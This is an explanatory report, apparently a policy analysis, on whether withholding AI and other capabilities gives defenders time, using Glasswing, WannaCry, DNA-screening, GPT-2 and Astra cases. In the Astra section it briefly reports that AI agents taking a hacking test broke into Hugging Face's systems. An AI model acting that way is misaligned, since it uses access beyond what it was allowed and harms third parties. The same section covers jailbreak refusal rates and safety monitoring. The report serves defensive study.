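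Excluded developers may also find an embargoed flaw themselves. According to OpenBSD's *Speculation* slides, the project's developers asked to join a later embargo on processor flaws and got no reply. They had signed no confidentiality agreement, so they looked for the next flaw themselves and worked on fixes in public, which drew some complaints from those who had signed. Admitting skilled outsiders to an embargo gives the coordinator some control over when they publish.

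### Anthropic's ledger and its critics

AI models create a different coordination problem. Defenders face thousands of separate flaws, each in a single product, rather than one flaw in many products. The work is easy to divide, and usually only a few people need to know about each flaw. Adding people should therefore speed up the work without making any one flaw more likely to leak, but it is hard to find enough of them.

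Besides giving partners access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic scans open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the people who maintain each project. A public ledger tracks the reports. Until Anthropic notifies a project, the entry shows only a date and a digital fingerprint of the finding. Outsiders can use the fingerprint to check later that Anthropic had the finding, without the entry revealing what it is.

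Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has counted the entries several times. His September figures appear in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his November figures.

| | Count of 8 September | Ledger of 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings claimed by Anthropic | 26,153 | 37,966 |
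| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calls it damning that two months brought almost 12,000 new findings and only 15 more fixes.

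The backlog is real, but the ledger counts far too few fixes. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside it lists 629 patched flaws on 2 November, because it counts every fix that maintainers released after a report, whether or not they replied. Garrity noted that it listed 421 in September. By that measure, maintainers fixed 208 flaws between the two counts, not 15. Garrity also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

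Some of the gap exists because the ledger is incomplete. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. It is also updated only in occasional batches, so a fix may be missing for weeks. The headline total of 37,966 includes every crash or suspicion that the models produced, before anyone had checked it. Dividing 217 by that total gives a fix rate of about 0.6%, while dividing 629 by the 5,087 findings that reached maintainers gives 12%.

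According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry marked as a duplicate matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump in duplicates is therefore weak evidence for what Garrity infers from it, that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic delays reporting them. The September count is better evidence for this worry, because it identified 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

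VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that its November post ends by advertising its products. That may explain the post's tone, but Anthropic's figures support its main finding. At about 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the roughly 4,460 reported flaws still unpatched in November. The ledger's critics and its owner agree that only a few hundred of the reported flaws had fixes when the 143-day head start ended.

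Anthropic attributes the delay to a shortage of people, and on the dashboard it calls independent human review "the rate limiting step". Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, and others were confirmed flaws that nobody had yet had time to report. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in an article reposted on longform.social.

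In October Anthropic offered projects a scanner that sends reports straight to maintainers who ask for them, without human review (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Poireault reports that Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. This moves reports from Anthropic's queue to the maintainers'. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

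### The load on maintainers

Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. By March 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced, some were getting hundreds at once. Zorz reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) that a Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

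Suppose a maintainer can handle three reports a week and starts to receive ten. After 20 weeks, about the length of the Mythos head start, 140 reports are waiting. If the maintainer takes them in order, the next one will wait almost 47 weeks. Sorting by severity would help if the ratings were reliable, but Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

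Better vulnerability reports don't necessarily save maintainers time. The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describe the AI reports sent to curl, a data transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg maintains and that is installed billions of times. Early reports described functions that didn't exist, and curl stopped paying for reports in February. Later reports were usually accurate about the code but often wrong about whether the bug was a security problem. Each one takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. The project also gets the same finding several times because many people run the same tools.

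Anthropic's reports caused curl similar trouble. Of the 34 published reports, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, with nine still waiting in early November. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they counted any real bug, including those a maintainer would never treat as a security risk, and they had reviewed only about a sixth of all findings. On 26 October curl began accepting reports of low and medium severity only in public, where anyone can see what others have already sent.

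Reviewing reported flaws now costs more than finding them. Stenberg quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, which is close to a full working year and would cost about $128,000.

A company with paid staff can handle far more flaws than volunteers can. In spring 2026 Microsoft fixed a near-record 167 flaws and Oracle at least 450, according to Stenberg. Microsoft owns the code, employs the people who repair it and can order them to drop other work. So the same flaw-finding tool helps a large company sooner than it helps volunteers, whose code the company may also use.

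### Does AI make coordination cheaper?

Models might remove the bottleneck they have created if they can check reports and write patches. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, but gives no figures for the time this saves.

A pilot by GitHub and its owner Microsoft offers better evidence. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the companies cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model did the first scan, a GitHub team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix. The checking took about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws,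 and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes similar work on Linux by the same Microsoft laboratory. Cornelißen's scanning service, KIberschutz, also checks every finding before reporting it.

| Programme | Flaws reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
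| Microsoft's Linux reports | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| KIberschutz | 120 | about 96 | 80% |

The comparison favours the small programmes, because the pilot chose projects that GitHub already funds and each programme picked what to report. Anthropic also sent more than half of its reports after the September count, so maintainers have had little time to deal with them. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by September, only about 27% of those older reports would have led to a patch. The most likely reason for the difference is the work done before a maintainer sees a report, much of which was done by people in all three small programmes. Anthropic's scans still led to more than three times as many fixes as the other three programmes combined.

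Maintainers disagree about which step takes the most time, and so about how much time AI can save. A maintainer of Netty, a project in the pilot, told GitHub that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them, because fixes depend on maintainers' limited hours. If so, a model that writes good patches would help a lot. Stenberg finds that the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the flaw, and that AI is still weak at understanding security context. In that case, automatic patches save time only on a step that is already short, and curl needs better judgement about what counts as a vulnerability.

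A maintainer of ImageMagick, another project in the pilot, used to spend 30 to 60 minutes understanding each report before starting on a fix, and said the checked reports made this much more efficient. If such reports let the maintainer in the earlier example handle nine a week instead of three, 20 reports would be waiting after 20 weeks instead of 140. But somebody has to pay the people who do the checking. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund for open-source security, given as credits for using Claude. Anthropic's earlier donations of $4 million in cash could pay reviewers directly, whereas credits buy more of the work that is already cheap, unless models get better at checking findings.

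AI also makes it harder to keep a joint repair secret, because attackers can use AI to build exploits from public clues, as in the Firefox experiments. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that open-source projects can therefore rely less on embargoes and must release fixes faster. Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for high and critical flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A maintainer with 140 reports waiting, most of them labelled high or critical, might not open a new one until ten months after its details became public.

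## Is a defence ready, and does it reach the systems at risk?

Even if a maintainer writes a fix for every report, the fixes protect nobody until they are installed on the machines that need them. The value of a delay therefore depends on how far the defence has progressed when the delay begins.

Sometimes nobody has found a defence yet, and even a year's delay may end before one is in place. Suppose that researchers have a 10% chance of finding a defence each month, and that installing it everywhere takes another two months (both figures are invented). With a three-month delay, the chance that the defence is in place by the time attackers get the capability is only 10%. It rises to 34% with a six-month delay and 65% with a year's delay.

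The benefit of delay is easier to predict when a defence exists but hasn't been deployed. If defenders install it on 10% of systems each week, each week of delay protects another 10%. After ten weeks every system has the defence, and more delay adds no protection against that attack.

A model that finds flaws mostly speeds up the work done before a patch is installed. Suppose defenders have a 60-day head start, spend 50 days finding a flaw and preparing a patch, and need 30 days to install it at a steady pace. When attackers get the capability on day 60, only a third of systems have the patch, and the rest are still vulnerable.

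### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, locking them for ransom. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited on 14 March, 59 days earlier. A working exploit leaked from the NSA had been public since mid-April.

In England, the WannaCry worm hit the National Health Service (NHS), whose 236 trusts ran hospitals and other services. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it locked 34 trusts out of devices, disrupted at least 46 others and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A security researcher probably limited the damage by triggering a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped the worm from locking more devices.

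The machines at risk were open to the worm for different reasons:

| Machines | Why they were open to attack | What could have protected them |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with Windows 7, which ran on over 90% of NHS devices | Trusts had not installed the March patch | Installing it |
| Computers with Windows XP | Microsoft no longer issued patches for XP | Replacing or isolating them |
| Scanners and other equipment with XP built in | Only the vendors could update them, and their support was often poor | Isolating them |

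Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available that trusts could have installed. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent them alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April. But nobody checked whether trusts had acted on the alerts, and NHS Digital had no power to make trusts install it. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

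On the day of the attack, NHS bodies finally asked every organisation to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or dealt with an infection. By Sunday evening, 44% of family doctors' practices had the patch. That figure includes any that had installed it before the attack, so it doesn't show how many did so afterwards.

Another two months might have helped the Windows 7 machines, but a trust that had ignored two alerts could have ignored a third. Trusts had already had much longer to replace XP, which ran on about 5% of the NHS's equipment. The government had told them in 2014 to plan their move away from it, but some systems couldn't run without it. An enforced deadline would probably have helped both groups of machines more than extra time.

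The National Audit Office found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership. Infected trusts tended to be large, and some trusts said that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain. Better firewall settings would have protected trusts whether or not they had installed the patch, so changing those settings could help when a head start is too short to patch everything.

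### How long installation takes

Remediation time is the time from learning of a flaw to having the fix installed. Landolt and colleagues used a software-sector average of 63 days in their release game and assumed that every system has the patch by then. But if installation proceeds steadily and the average system takes 63 days, the last one takes 126.

In the earlier example, the attacker had an exploit in week 7, the defender shipped a patch in week 10, and installation took nine weeks, for total damage of 8. If installation takes 18 weeks, the damage is 12.5. If the attacker is ready only in week 12, the damage is 3.1 with nine weeks of installation and 7.6 with 18, so slow installation takes away much of the benefit of patching first.

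Average remediation times can also leave out the systems that nobody ever patches, because they are usually calculated only from flaws that have been fixed. A company that fixes 90 of its 100 flaws in 20 days each and never touches the other ten has an average remediation time of 20 days. The share of flaws still open after a given time is more informative. In 2024, Verizon measured this for a US government list of flaws that attackers were using. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of them, and about 8% were still open after a year.

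Fixes reach users much faster when software updates itself. If a browser has a new release every four weeks, a finished fix waits two weeks on average. With the weekly releases of Firefox and Chrome, the average wait is three and a half days, and then users only have to restart the browser.

Power plants and factories are among the hardest systems to patch. In a post from September 2026, the blogger jyn argued that deploying fixes is now harder than writing them, because engineers often need physical access to critical systems or have to update them in stages to avoid downtime. jyn also noted that a patched Linux kernel doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012.

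Suppose a plant patches its systems only during a planned shutdown once a year. Even if a patch is ready on the first day of a 143-day head start like that of Mythos Preview, the chance that a shutdown falls within that period is only about 39%. If the plant shuts down every two years, the chance is about 20%. A slightly longer head start would help few more of these plants, and it would have to last a year or two to help all of them.

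Isolating such equipment from other networks is usually quicker than patching it. NHS trusts could have protected their XP scanners this way, although staff might have had to move the images by hand. jyn recommends more isolation and a rule that updates to critical systems require physical access. The physical access rule would stop attackers from sending malicious updates over the network, but would also slow down every genuine update. The post's proposal of deadlines for fixing flaws, with public money for hospitals and local governments, would better address what went wrong in the NHS.

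### The DNA-screening patch

Defenders sometimes deploy a defence before they disclose the danger. Many suppliers of custom DNA use software to screen each order for genes that encode toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. The software did not recognise the redesigned genes, but the proteins they encoded might still have been toxic.

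The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Jacob Beal, whose team makes one of the screening programs, tested it on 10,000 redesigned versions of a toxin, and it caught almost none. When Horvitz and Wittmann brought a paper on their findings to a workshop that October, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

They instead worked in confidence with suppliers and makers of screening software, following a procedure that computer emergency response teams use for software flaws. Beal asked, "Who can we safely tell?", according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The group decided to include anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, since such people already knew enough. After ten months, the group had a patch, which went to DNA suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find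 — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues first made the findings public in December 2024 in a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. *Science* published the final version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, on 2 October 2025.

The full study covered 72 harmful proteins and about 76,000 redesigns, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. At first, two of the four screening programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most of the redesigns through, according to a summary in Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one program flagged only about 23%.

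The makers of three programs then updated them. After the updates, the four programs detected an average of 72% of all redesigns, and 97% of those that seemed most likely to work like the original protein, according to Wittmann and colleagues. The 97% matters more, since a redesigned toxin that doesn't work is harmless. But that figure depends on computer predictions of which designs would work, because the group made none of the proteins. The improvement is also hard to state as one number, because the 23% describes a single program and the later figures are averages.

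The patch spread easily because a few makers could update the software that many suppliers relied on. The suppliers' customers had nothing to install, unlike the users of a web browser. The group also faced few attackers. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order harmful proteins.

The group kept less from attackers than a developer who withholds a model, because the AI design tools were open source all along and only their ability to defeat the screening was secret. The tools may also not have been good enough for a real attack. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* describes laboratory tests with harmless proteins, in which common tools from early 2024 could not reliably rewrite a given protein. The secrecy lasted a little over a year and may therefore have prevented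 few attacks or none, but the defence was ready before better design tools arrived.

The patch improves detection of AI redesigns, but dangerous orders can still get through for two reasons it doesn't address. Ticong notes that some suppliers don't screen orders at all. Others can fail to stop an order for a known virus. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them.

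*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether the patched programs still detect redesigned genes when a customer orders them in short pieces. The researchers cut 5,505 genes into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four programs did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers used only redesigns that at least three of the programs had already detected as whole genes. The results therefore show how much harder detection becomes with fragments, but provide little information about the redesigns that had escaped detection as whole genes.

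All four programs still look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. If future AI tools can design working toxins that share very little with any known one, this screening will miss them. Wittmann and colleagues propose software that predicts what a sequence does, but report that nobody has a version ready to deploy. Suppliers therefore have a working defence against today's designs but not yet against those that may follow, so any further delay would be most useful for research into such software.

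Publication also raised a problem that software makers rarely face, because even a patched program could be vulnerable to the next redesign. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper as too vague for others to reproduce. Horvitz then funded a non-profit group to decide, person by person, who may see the sensitive details. This let the group warn every supplier without publishing the full method.

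### Removing whole classes of flaws

When defenders patch flaws one at a time, they must find each flaw before attackers do. Formal verification avoids this by proving mathematically that a program cannot go wrong in a specified way. It used to be too slow for most software. For example, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs build on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

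The proofs build on tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already runs on these libraries. A fuzz test runs a program on many varied inputs and checks for crashes, but it can't rule out crashes on inputs it hasn't tried. Claude proved that the test programs will finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on every input below 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

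The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average almost 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody could read them all, but a computer checks every step. People still have to decide whether the property Claude proved is the one users need.

A library can have that property and still be insecure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only 239 ways into the code and assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary computers use. A program for an Intel chip consists of different machine instructions, so the proof doesn't automatically carry over. A program can also give a stranger the wrong file without crashing.

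Within those limits, a proof, unlike a patch, covers flaws that nobody has found and still holds when attackers get a better model. Defenders who patch everything that Mythos Preview finds may have to start again when a stronger model comes out.

This makes a delay more valuable only if defenders finish in time. In the earlier invented example, software starts with 1,000 flaws. Each week, defenders patch 5% of the flaws that remain, and attackers find 5% of those they don't yet know. Suppose 700 of the flaws are memory errors. Defenders could instead stop patching for 16 weeks while they work on a change that then rules out every memory error, and afterwards patch the other flaws at the old rate. The table assumes that every system installs the changes immediately.

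| Delay | Patching only: flaws left | Patching only: attackers' usable stock | Memory errors first: flaws left | Memory errors first: attackers' usable stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 540 | 248 | 1,000 | 460 |
| 24 weeks | 292 | 207 | 199 | 141 |

After 12 weeks, defenders who chose the durable defence have gained nothing from it, and attackers hold almost twice as many usable flaws as they would under patching alone. By 24 weeks, those defenders are ahead. The lasting difference is larger if developers keep adding 20 flaws a week. Patching alone never brings the total below 400, but the total can eventually fall to about 120 if proofs also keep out new memory errors, which make up 14 of the 20.

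Defenders can patch and verify code at the same time, especially if AI does most of the proving. They could reasonably patch the flaws that attackers are likely to find soon and verify widely used code that changes slowly. For new code, developers can choose a programming language that rules out most memory errors, as jyn recommends.

Sources disagree about how much software could be verified within one delay. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could make proofs cheap enough to end the race to patch the next flaw, but Galois is a company that works on verification. Strange Attractor's more cautious *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines the lower-risk choice for verification (the Linux kernel has tens of millions), and recommends other measures for larger programs that need protection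 sooner.

A proof also doesn't fix copies of a library that are already installed. If Claude had to fix bugs in the library before proving it free of the specified errors, users are still exposed until they install the new version. A hospital scanner with a ten-year-old copy inside would gain nothing until its vendor updated it. If the library already had none of those errors, the proof protects no additional machine, though defenders then know they can look for bugs elsewhere.

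## Does withholding a capability from everyone give defenders time?

The makers of DNA-screening software were able to improve it because they could test it on redesigned genes. But under an embargo, everyone outside the developer has to prepare for a capability without using it. Such preparation works only if defenders can build a defence from a description of the danger, someone gives them that description, and they act on it.

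Even when an embargo opens no capability gap, as in Landolt and colleagues' game, two sides with the same tools can use the delay very differently, as Britain and Germany did in the Second World War. The lack of a gap is the usual objection to an embargo.

### Window, 1942–43

By early 1942, British scientists had a cheap way to jam radar. Bombers would drop bundles of metal-coated paper strips, code-named Window, each about half as long as the radar's wavelength. Strips of that length reflect the signal strongly, so a cloud of them fills the screen with false echoes that hide the aircraft.

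German radar guided the guns and night fighters that were shooting down British bombers, so Bomber Command had good reason to want Window, the radar-jamming strips. But Britain's own air defences also relied on radar, and anyone who picked up a strip could copy it. Fighter Command and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, feared that Germany would use the strips in a new bombing campaign against British cities, so the government held them back.

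German engineers had already tested similar strips, called Düppel, in 1942, but the German air force held them back for fear that Britain would copy them.

Britain used the wait to test Window against its own radar and to work on night-fighter sets with much shorter wavelengths. Window confused some of the new sets too, but an American design performed better, and Britain ordered it. In Germany, Hermann Göring was so afraid of a leak that he restricted work on Düppel, which also held back work on defences against it.

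By the summer of 1943 the British had less to fear from German use of Window and more to gain from using it themselves. Most German bombers were busy in Russia and the Mediterranean, better British radar was on its way, and Bomber Command was losing nearly 5% of its aircraft on a typical raid on the Ruhr. Churchill approved Window in July, and bombers first dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July. Bomber Command lost 12 of the 791 bombers on that raid, compared with about 37 at the Ruhr loss rate. The raids on Hamburg over the following days killed roughly 37,000 people.

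German defences recovered quickly. Pilots of single-seat fighters attacked bombers that they could see in the light of searchlights and fires, a tactic the Germans were already testing before Hamburg. Engineers modified ground radar to distinguish fast aircraft from the slowly falling strips by the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the target moves. Night fighters also got a new radar with a longer wavelength, which the British strips did not match. On 23 August Bomber Command lost 56 of 727 aircraft over Berlin, which was farther away than Hamburg.

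Germany could probably have done in the year before Hamburg much of what it did in the months after. Both sides had the same capability during the wait, so the difference in readiness came from how they used the time. When Germany dropped Düppel on Britain that autumn and in the raids on London in early 1944, British night fighters could still find many of the bombers. Germany had few bombers left by then, so better radar was only part of the reason.

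The delay also left British crews without an existing protection for a year. But the advantage lasted only weeks once Germany had seen the strips. Using them in 1942 would probably have given Britain a similarly short advantage, at a time when it had fewer bombers to protect.

Preparing for Window was easy in one respect, because the radar engineers worked for the same government as the inventors and could test their equipment against real strips. An AI developer that keeps a model to itself usually has to rely on outsiders to prepare the defenses.

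### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam among the model's possible misuses. The company published only the smallest of four versions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim of withholding the others as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

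The larger versions followed in stages over nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found each version's text.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released (parameters) | Credibility score out of 10 | What other groups had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Built a similar model, GROVER, and held back its large versions |
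| August | 774 million | 6.72 | Replicated GPT-2 in more than five places and published one full-size copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Released larger models |

The full-size copy came from Brown University. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could reproduce many of GPT-2's results with about $50,000 worth of computing. The team had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators and failed.

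Other groups could have ended the embargo sooner. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who planned to publish a replica and changed his mind after talking to researchers. Hugging Face, an AI company, also kept some of its models private. The delay lasted six months partly because people outside OpenAI cooperated, and it ended when one group disagreed.

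During those months OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and similar schemes, but no working tools, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think news coverage of the initial release had prompted the discussion. They warn that such monitoring would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. By November OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

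The nine quiet months could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. The second explanation is more likely, because no known wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full releases. There also seems to have been little left to withhold after August, since the last step raised the credibility score by only 0.19 points.

Defenders did use some of the time. OpenAI shared the larger models with four research organisations, after lengthy negotiations over legal terms. In May it published about 250,000 samples of text from each version, so anyone could train a detector on the largest model's writing without having the model. Publishing samples is a useful compromise between releasing a model and withholding it entirely, because the samples helped defenders much more than they helped would-be propagandists.

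The detectors were still not good enough. In August OpenAI estimated that a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and in November its own detector identified about 95% of the largest model's text. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it flags 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged articles are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about 100 machine-written articles and ten human ones.

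Detection did not work out as hoped. In 2023 OpenAI launched a detector for text from newer models, but in the company's tests it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. GPT-2 also became cheap to reproduce. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size for $672, a little over 1% of the Brown estimate.

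GPT-2's delay may have been most useful as practice. Oren Etzioni, whose institute helped build GROVER, praised the gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights private and let customers use the model through its servers. Stability AI also restricted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion at first in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

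### Voice Engine, 2024

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave access to a few partner companies but not to the public. OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication, in which a customer proves their identity by speaking.

In theory, this was an ideal use of an embargo. Banks had a clear public warning, and they could prepare without a voice-cloning model by no longer accepting voices as proof of identity.

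But the warning came after voice cloning was already available to the public. ElevenLabs had offered it since January 2023. The following month, a journalist used its software to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. In January 2024, two months before OpenAI's announcement, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. Fraudsters therefore lost very little when OpenAI withheld its own model.

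Some banks also ignored the warning. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints. OpenAI had set no release date and had no power over the banks. A bank that kept its old system could avoid the cost of replacing it, at least until its customers lost money.

### OpenAI's hold on Astra

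The embargoes of 2026 concerned much more dangerous models. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that a different model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety framework. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

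OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but judged its safeguards good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

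OpenAI spent the time mainly on its own defences. It isolated its research computers more strictly from the internet and expanded a monitoring system that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests with prompts designed to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

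That is a large improvement, but OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone, because an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would still get past them about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including automatic filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

Hospitals and software makers got much less from the 27 days. They knew a stronger hacking model was coming, but most could not use it to search their own code. Astra found two unknown flaws while OpenAI was testing it on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the company was reporting them to the maintainers. Everyone else had only a general warning, and many organisations take longer than 27 days to install an ordinary patch.

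The embargo did help make a capability gap possible. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model first, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI gave the advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak. Ordinary customers got a version that refused such work. Without controls that could tell these groups apart, OpenAI would have had to either give attackers the full capability or withhold it from everyone.

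Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, while OpenAI was still holding Astra back. The release gave attackers a strong new tool, but the hold kept a stronger one from them, because Astra was much better at writing exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, nearly twice what Z.ai claims for GLM-5.3. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test.

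### Why six weeks at Anthropic may be three days for the world

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November two delays at Anthropic, the company he leads. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing its models, some of them to alignment work.

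Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

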